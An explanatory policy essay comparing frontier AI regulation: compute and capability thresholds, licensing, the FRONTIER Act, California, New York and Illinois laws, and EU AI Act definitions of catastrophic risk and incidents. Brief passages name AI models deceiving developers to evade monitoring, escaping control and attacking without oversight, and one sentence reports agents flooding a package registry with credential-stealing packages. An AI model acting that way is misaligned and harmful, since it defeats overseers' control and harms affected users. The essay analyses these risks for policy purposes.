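# Dangerous AI capability thresholds: narrow legal definitions or broad licensing

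## What are capability thresholds, and what do narrow and broad regulation mean?

A capability threshold is the point at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something dangerous enough to call for action. One example is the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. AI companies set thresholds for themselves, and since 2023 governments have also set them in executive orders, laws and bills. Lawmakers disagree about where to set thresholds and what should happen when a model crosses one.

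Officials usually have to make a decision when a company has finished training a model that outperforms everything on the market and plans to release it within weeks. They may let the release go ahead, require the company to publish what it knows about the risks, insist on tests, or order a delay. In a country with a licensing law, the company would need officials' permission first.

Waiting to see whether anyone gets hurt is a poor option. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gives three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them. Once a model is in wide use, nobody can reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread quickly through theft, imitation or open publication, which lets people get around the developer's safeguards.

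### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven in May 2026. The list keeps changing as new models are released.

Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They left out specialised models, such as one that searches for toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules would suit those better. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for use in regulation, and much of the legislative work since has gone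 into writing a more precise one.

A legal threshold is a level that triggers a legal consequence when reached. A compute threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A capability threshold is based on what the finished model can do.

Many capability thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of doing something harmful above what it would be with the tools they already have. Suppose 5 in 100 novices can complete a step towards a weapon with a search engine and textbooks, and 15 in 100 can when they also have the model. The uplift is 10 percentage points, and citing only the 15 would overstate the model's contribution. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses the same comparison. It counts only weapons assistance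 "that is not publicly available" and excludes information that a person could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Laws that require such frameworks mostly leave the developer to choose the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would have large developers identify the risk thresholds they use, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. Licensing gives the state a much larger role by forbidding developers to train or release a class of models without government permission.

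### Four things a law can measure

Training compute is the simplest measure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, and an inspector can check it without assessing what the model can do. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that proxies for proxies tend to drift from their original purpose. As algorithms improve, a model trained with compute below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it. Sexton accepts compute as a workable proxy for now but argues that definitions should become capability-based as the frontier advances.

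A law can base its threshold directly on measured capability. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order sets no compute threshold, so a small model with unusual hacking ability could qualify. But officials can generally measure capability only after training, which is too late for a rule about whether a model may be trained. *Legal Considerations* notes that good tests of general-purpose models are also hard to build.

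Expected risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Two copies of one model can have equal capabilities and very different risks if one sits behind strong safeguards with vetted users and anyone can download the other. The FRONTIER Act uses expected risk for its central standard. A developer's precautions are acceptable when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. In effect, officials and auditors would compare two products:

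probability of benefit × size of benefit, against probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe.

The advantage of this approach is that it allows a powerful model that is demonstrably safe. But it requires numbers that nobody can yet estimate well, and *Legal Considerations* says risk is even harder to measure than capability.

The last of the four is actual harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a draft federal bill with the California and New York laws, which define a reportable incident largely by actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Actual harm is easier to establish than a forecast, though investigators may still argue over its cause. It is of little use to an official who has to make a decision about a model before its release.

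The measures closer to what the public cares about are available later, with compute first and actual harm last. That seems to be why legislators combine them. The FRONTIER Act uses compute to decide which models it covers and expected risk to decide whether precautions are good enough. Actual harm is one of several events that count as a "critical safety incident".

*Legal Considerations* describes one more candidate, novelty. US chemicals law already works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and a manufacturer needs permission to make anything that is not on it. A similar AI law would cover models that regulators do not yet understand, and would stop covering each model once they became familiar with it. Deciding when a model has become familiar is difficult, and would probably again require a proxy or an official's judgement.

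### Reach and consequence

People who argue over "narrow" and "broad" regulation are often arguing about both a law's reach (which models it covers) and its consequence (what it does to a model once covered). A narrow definition limits reach by applying only when listed and precisely described capabilities or harms are present, while a licence is one possible consequence of being covered. A government could combine the two by requiring a licence only for models that cross one precisely defined capability threshold.

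The legal consequences of crossing a threshold range from mild to severe. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish or report something but doesn't restrict release. A testing rule requires the developer to examine the model or let someone else examine it. Under a stop-order rule, the developer may release the model until officials suspend or restrict it. A prior-permission rule makes release, and sometimes training, unlawful until officials approve it.

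The grid below gives one example for each combination. Most of the AI laws come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The description of the FRONTIER Act's emergency power comes from PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, describes their bill in the bottom row. The bottom-left cell contains a biosecurity law that Anderljung and colleagues offered as a model for AI. "Narrower" and "wider" compare the two entries in the same row.

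| Consequence | Narrower reach | Wider reach |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53: the largest frontier developers publish safety frameworks | EU AI Act, lower tier: developers of general-purpose models, including far smaller ones, document them |
| Testing | Illinois's SB 315: frontier developers submit to outside evaluation | EU AI Act, upper tier: developers evaluate models above a lower compute line, plus any that officials designate |
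| Stop order | US export directive of June 2026: non-US citizens lose access to two named models | FRONTIER Act (bill): the Commerce Secretary may suspend or limit any frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Prior permission | US Federal Select Agent Program: most people who hold listed pathogens or toxins must register with the government | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill): advanced AI development pauses until a new agency has set rules and model reviews |

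According to CSIS, the EU AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law. The duties shown here are documentation and testing, despite the Act's common reputation as the heavy option. The June directive applied to only two models but cut off most of the world from them. A politician could reasonably support either measure and oppose the other.

The two questions interact because mistakes about which models to cover do more harm when the law's requirements are stricter. A disclosure law that covers fifty harmless models makes their developers fill in unnecessary forms, while a permission law with the same flaw delays fifty products. Failing to cover a dangerous model is harmful under either law, though a permission law may do extra damage if the public assumes that anything on sale has passed an inspection.

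### From licensing to safety frameworks, and back

In 2023, licensing was close to the centre of the debate. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated it for powerful models. Anderljung and colleagues cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey in which support was 70 percent.

Their proposal was more cautious than that climate might suggest. It had three parts: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was the strictest compliance option, after voluntary certification and penalties from a supervisory authority. A licence is meant to prevent violations rather than punish them afterwards. A licence to deploy would resemble drug approval, where a company may sell only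 drugs that have passed the required tests. A licence to develop would be closer to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before they fly. A development licence might also be necessary, they thought, because thieves can steal a model before its release and because companies use models internally, and test them on small groups, well before launch.

They thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought imposing it on the models of 2023 could create burdens out of proportion to the danger. They also worried that early rules would lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that regulators who knew less than the companies would end up serving the companies' interests, and that compliance costs would protect established firms from newcomers. Much of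 the later argument over licensing is about whether their conditions for it are now met.

President Biden opted for reporting. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), of October 30, placed certain reporting duties on companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered large models trained on broad data that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gave three examples:

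- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition if it was capable of these uses, even if its developer had added safeguards to block them. Assessing capability takes judgement, but a company needs to know whether it must file a report. The order therefore set a temporary compute threshold for companies to use until the Commerce Department could write a detailed technical test. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

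California's SB 1047 would have put obligations on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors, and it included a "kill switch" provision for fully shutting down a model. *Legal Considerations* traces how the bill's scope changed in the legislature. The May 2024 version covered models above a compute threshold *or* with similar performance, which would have included those of efficient newcomers. The final version covered only models that exceeded the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. He objected in part that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the expensive ones the bill targeted.

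After the veto, state legislators settled on safety frameworks. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a kill switch. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law, and it cautioned that the measures everyone accepts are a lowest common denominator.

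In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House, until then set on deregulation, responded by briefly considering government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". Under the milder order that Trump signed in June, developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A separate clause bars any reading of that section as authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the administration issued an export directive that cut off access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

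Congress has since produced proposals that vary in strength. A bipartisan House bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A Senate draft reported in September would let the federal government block models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Sanders and Casar announced their proposed pause the same month. The newest proposal is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026 to increase oversight of the most advanced AI development, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

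## Which models does a law cover?

Legislators usually start with training compute, and many add a test of the developer's size. The European Union (EU) presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the stricter tier of its AI Act once training has used more than 10^25 operations. American laws set the threshold at 10^26, ten times higher. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10^26, though the decree that sets the figure adds conditions about the model's technology and risks.

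The American threshold of 10^26 operations dates from Biden's 2023 executive order. The Institute for Law & AI explains in *Legal Considerations* that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above 10^26 would have been a significant step into unknown territory. Nobody had measured a particular danger at that level of compute. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent threshold for biology models. It covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so it would not cover a specialised biology model, however much compute was used to train it.

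### How to work out a model's training compute

A developer can estimate the figure from two numbers. Parameters are the values inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For a standard language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

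Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the EU line, so the stricter EU rules presumptively apply. It is about a third of the American line of 10^26, so the American rules do not apply. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU line after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the American line after about 42 trillion.

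Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU line.

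### Training after the main run

The formula describes the main training run. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. These later stages now account for much of what makes a model useful, so it matters whether a law counts them.

The main laws count compute from later training as well as the original run. The EU AI Act uses cumulative compute, and its preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California. Suppose a developer spends 8.5 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches 10^26, but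 the total of 1.05 × 10^26 does. A model can also cross a compute threshold after its release if the developer keeps training it.

Adding up all the training still leaves some awkward cases:

- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability for far less compute. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention distillation.
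- **Other people's models.** The final version of SB 1047 had a separate line for fine-tuning a covered model, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The FRONTIER Act could be read as adding the modifier's compute to the original total, which would make a frontier developer of a small firm that lightly adjusts a very large open model.
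- **Compute at the time of use.** A model that works on a problem for an hour can do things that the same model cannot do in a minute. None of these laws count those operations, because they are not training.

### Revenue and spending

A law based on compute alone would put the same duties on a university as on a company with billions in sales. California's SB 53 therefore reserves its main duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. New York originally set its threshold by how much a developer had spent on compute, then switched to California's revenue figure. According to CSIS, Illinois's SB 315 has a similar structure but requires outside evaluation.

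The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier before it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor.

| Law and tier | Training compute | Size of developer | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Above 10^25, or designation by the Commission | No test | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
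| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Main duties on large developers | Publish a safety framework; submit to outside evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), frontier developer | Above 10^26 | Any size | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report safety incidents |
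| FRONTIER Act (bill), large | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish a safety framework, register, and pass a yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also retain an independent verifier for continuing assessment |

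A company has to meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. This keeps a conglomerate with enormous sales and a modest AI programme out of the higher tiers, although California would count it as large as soon as it trained one model above 10^26 operations. It also keeps out a research laboratory that spends $2 billion and sells almost nothing. Even if that laboratory were among the most advanced in the world, it would have only the lightest duties until its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

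The bill counts training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation as development spending, so a company that spends more on safety testing moves slightly closer to the next tier. This is unlikely to change many decisions, because the thresholds are $1 billion and $10 billion.

These figures come from the bill its sponsors introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and the sponsors can still change the numbers. They had already rewritten the June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). In a Trahan press release carried by Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the July text "meaningfully better". Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, praised its auditing provisions and its narrower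 override of state law.

### Designation in the EU

The EU can cover models below its compute threshold. The European Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An annex to the Act lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider, which *Legal Considerations* describes as a mix of technical inputs, test results and reach. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the number of registered users.

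A developer whose model is above 10^25 can also argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. So in the EU, compute creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Under the American laws, compute determines whether a model is covered, and no official can bring in a model below the threshold, however capable it proves. The nearest American equivalent to the Commission's discretion is the National Security Agency's determination under Trump's June order, which rests on cyber ability and leads only to voluntary cooperation.

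Designation depends on somebody noticing the model. A developer below the threshold has fewer reports to file, so the Commission may have to rely on public benchmarks and user numbers, which mostly become available after release. User numbers are also a poor guide to severe harm, because a model with 500 users could do a great deal of damage if one of them were trying to make a weapon. Still, designation provides some way to cover a model that is cheap to train but unexpectedly dangerous, and the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent.

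### What a 10^26 line misses

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of that year, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic counts operations the way SB 53 does, this definition left out some of the most capable models in the world during the law's first year.

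The FRONTIER Act's company tests do not fix this, even for a firm as large as Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, a model above 10^26 operations. One that never did so would be outside the bill however much it spent. Even for a covered company, the duties mostly concern its frontier models. The safety framework must cover "each frontier model", and the Commerce Secretary's emergency power applies only to frontier models. A company in the top tier could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, find that it outperformed everything else on the market, and release it without the transparency report that the bill requires for larger models.

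The gap will probably widen. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. A developer can then reach a given level of ability with a sixth of the compute that it needed a year earlier. For a model that needs 10^26 operations today:

- after 6 months, an equally capable model needs about 4.1 × 10^25
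- after 12 months, about 1.7 × 10^25
- after 24 months, about 2.8 × 10^24.

If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed to match today's 10^26 model will fall to the EU threshold of 10^25 in log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. After that, a developer could match the model without passing even the EU threshold. If efficiency only triples each year, half the estimated rate, the same fall takes about 25 months.

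This arithmetic applies to models that match today's best. Developers will also use the better algorithms to train larger and more capable models, some of which will exceed 10^26. The American threshold may therefore continue to cover the most capable models while missing those that follow a year behind. That is tolerable if the law is meant to watch whatever is newest and least understood, but it is a serious failure if the law is meant to stop a model from helping a novice make a pathogen, because the help is just as useful when it comes from a cheaper model.

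### The case for compute as a first filter

Compute can be known earlier than any of the alternatives, since a developer usually has the figure before there is a model to test. The FRONTIER Act uses this to cover companies that have only begun training. *Legal Considerations* notes that many consider compute more reliable than parameter count or dataset size, the other easily measured inputs, because it tracks performance more closely and is difficult to manipulate.

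An inspector with access to the developer's records can easily check how much compute was used to train a model, but outsiders' estimates are much less reliable. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so people who relied on them may have believed that models were above 10^26 operations when they were not. A regulator would need the power to inspect developers' records, including those of companies that say they are below the threshold.

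Most supporters of compute lines propose them as a filter to pick out models for capability testing, not as a measure of danger. This is a good use of compute. Later tests can clear a harmless model with modest effort, but nobody will look again at a dangerous model that the filter misses. The line should therefore be set low, with light duties attached, and on current evidence 10^26 is too high. The EU's 10^25 is more suitable, though it means more paperwork for models that turn out to be harmless. Even that figure will need to come down if efficiency keeps improving at close to the estimated rate.

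### Keeping the line up to date

The Commission can amend the EU's threshold and add benchmarks as technology changes. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can enact them. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years. That official could only increase them, so lowering one would take another act of Congress.

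This seems inconsistent with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must choose the threshold that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it makes 10^26 affordable for ordinary companies and so brings in models no longer considered frontier. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models can reach the same abilities with less compute. The bill lets the Under Secretary act on only one of these reasons. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a "risk-based framework", but its treatment of thresholds fits that description poorly.

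American export controls on supercomputers show how a numerical threshold can go wrong. In the 1990s officials defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial machines soon passed the limit. The Clinton administration had the authority to raise it and did so repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers, but had trouble keeping pace. Eventually the measure itself stopped making sense, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations*.

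American rulemaking is slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, collect public comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of major rules typically adds more months. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of 36 in the two years allowed between reviews.

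The Supreme Court also limited agencies' discretion in *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An official who wanted to lower a threshold, or replace compute with another measure, would need clear authority from Congress. The FRONTIER Act is explicit about increases, so a court would probably strike down a decrease.

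A law can avoid relying on slow updates by building the change into its definition. The performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 did this by comparing models with one trained using 10^26 operations *in 2024*. This fixed the level of ability while letting the compute needed to reach it fall over time. The test would have covered more and more models, since by 2026, at Ho and colleagues' rate, about 2.8 × 10^24 operations would have been enough. In contrast, the $100 million cost floor in the final version would have excluded larger and larger models as computing got cheaper, and no agency could have changed that floor.

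### Covering the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that a law should instead cover companies based on their characteristics, such as how much they spend on AI research and development, and govern how they manage risk across all their work. A developer could not avoid such a law by keeping a model just under a compute threshold, distilling it from a larger one, or using it only internally. Small firms and universities would fall outside the law without needing an exemption.

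Recent evidence about compute strengthens this proposal. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, yet still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies find those algorithms by running many experiments, most of which aren't counted in a released model's compute total. Total development spending includes these experiments, so it is likely a better predictor of which companies will produce the next dangerous capability than the size of any single training run.

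Company-based rules also have gaps, because dangerous models are not always developed or held by big spenders. As methods spread, a small developer may reproduce last year's frontier models for a small fraction of their original cost. Someone who steals a model or modifies an openly published one spends very little. Spending tests also give companies a reason to move work into separate firms, which is why the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates. And a company test does not identify which of a developer's models deserve attention, so officials would still need capability tests to distinguish dangerous models from low-risk ones such as translation tools.

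A fairly small change could make the FRONTIER Act a company-based law. The Act now uses spending only to sort companies that have already crossed the 10^26 compute threshold. Congress could instead cover any company that spends at least $1 billion on AI development, and apply the safety framework to every general-purpose model that company trains. The Act would then cover the Claude models below 10^26. To cover other companies' models, it would still need a compute threshold nearer 10^25 and a power to designate individual models.

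## How much harm counts as catastrophic?

American frontier AI laws cover only very large harms, defined as catastrophic risks. The definition determines which dangers a developer's safety framework must address and helps determine which events the developer must report. The EU AI Act uses two terms for these purposes, systemic risk and serious incident, and both cover much more.

### The American definition, phrase by phrase

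California's SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, set the pattern in 2025. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
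- acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which excludes trivial dangers and those nobody could have anticipated. But the statute sets no probability threshold for "material". A one-in-ten chance of disaster surely qualifies and a one-in-a-billion chance surely doesn't, but developers have to use their own judgement in between.

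The definition covers risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so it applies even before release. Including "storage" means it also covers the risk that someone will steal the model.

A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its main cause, but the law does not say how much help is enough. Earlier bills were more exact. One version of California's vetoed SB 1047 counted harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE text, had a test for harms that came about through another person's crime. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the crime had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those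 activities that better design or security could have prevented. New York dropped this test when it adopted California's wording.

Deaths and serious injuries count equally towards the total of more than 50 people, so 12 deaths and 39 serious injuries are enough. The $1 billion threshold covers damage to tangible or intangible property, which probably includes destroyed data. It is less clear whether the threshold also covers income a business loses while its computers are down. A fall in share prices does not count. Without that exclusion, bad publicity that took 0.1 percent off the value of a trillion-dollar company would count as a catastrophe.

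The single-incident condition leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If a model helped fraudsters take $100,000 from each of 20,000 people, the losses would come to $2 billion, but they would not qualify because each fraud is separate. The statute doesn't define an incident, so lawyers could argue over whether a computer worm that hits 300 companies in three weeks causes one incident or 300.

The list of causes excludes some large harms. If a model gave wrong dosing advice that killed 60 patients, the deaths would not count, because giving such advice is not one of the three listed causes. New York's original text set a higher threshold, 100 people, but accepted a wider range of causes. It covered any unsupervised conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

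The list of causes is deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that an expert group convened by the governor advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older tools such as search engines. In the committee's view, each cause would once have required expert knowledge.

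Marginal risk also explains why SB 53, like the FRONTIER Act, excludes information that people can already find elsewhere. Another foundation model doesn't count as an alternative source, so a developer can't defend its chatbot by showing that a rival's provides the same information. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model didn't contribute materially.

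### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

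Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which replaced the original RAISE text, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, both repeat California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted Illinois version closely tracks the other two laws. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and that period can start once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

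The FRONTIER Act keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but changes other terms. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the weapons clause also covers help with a "cyber weapon", a term the bill does not define. The help no longer has to be expert-level, but it must be unavailable to the public. Stolen weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt.

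California and New York had both considered requiring reports of incidents that injured no one. In September 2025, California's legislators limited some reporting categories to events that cause actual harm, in amendments meant to satisfy opponents. New York's original text covered the escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model and the critical failure of safety controls, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The replacement text leaves out most of these near misses.

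### The European definitions

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either a model's reach or its actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

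The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. It lists four risks that signatories must always address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble those on the American list, but harmful manipulation has no American counterpart. CSIS counts such societal risks among the main differences between the two systems.

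A serious incident is an event that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is therefore enough, whereas California's catastrophic-risk test requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A breach of rights may also be enough, even if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

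The European definition has its own weakness because legislators wrote it for finished AI products and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so an attack that steals data and hurts nobody may not qualify. The European Commission tried to fix this in its guidelines by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines don't bind the courts and don't define "serious".

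This uncertainty may already have affected reporting. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It did not report an episode in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

### A ransomware attack on hospitals

Suppose a criminal gang subscribes to a frontier model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model helps the gang break into a hospital group's network and write ransomware, which locks the hospitals' files until the group pays. Gang members choose the target and supervise the attack. The hospitals close for two weeks, 12 patients die, nobody else is seriously injured, and property losses reach $700 million. The model's developer has annual revenue above $500 million, sells the model in California and the EU, and has signed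 the Code of Practice.

In California, the developer has no duty to report the attack because there were too few victims and the losses were too small. The cause doesn't qualify either. The law counts a model's help with a weapon of mass destruction, but it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The developer must still follow its published safety framework, as it had to before the attack.

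In the EU, the 12 deaths make the attack a serious incident. The developer must document it and report it to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code allows ten days for a first report if someone has died, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Hospitals probably count as critical infrastructure, but a two-week closure may not be "irreversible". Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the developer can keep selling the model.

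The table changes one fact at a time and shows whether the developer would have to report.

| Changed fact | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No: wrong cause, too little harm | No: too little harm | Yes |
| 60 patients die | No: humans supervised the attack | Yes, if the ransomware is a "cyber weapon" | Yes |
| The gang leaves the model to attack unsupervised | No: too little harm | No: too little harm | Yes |
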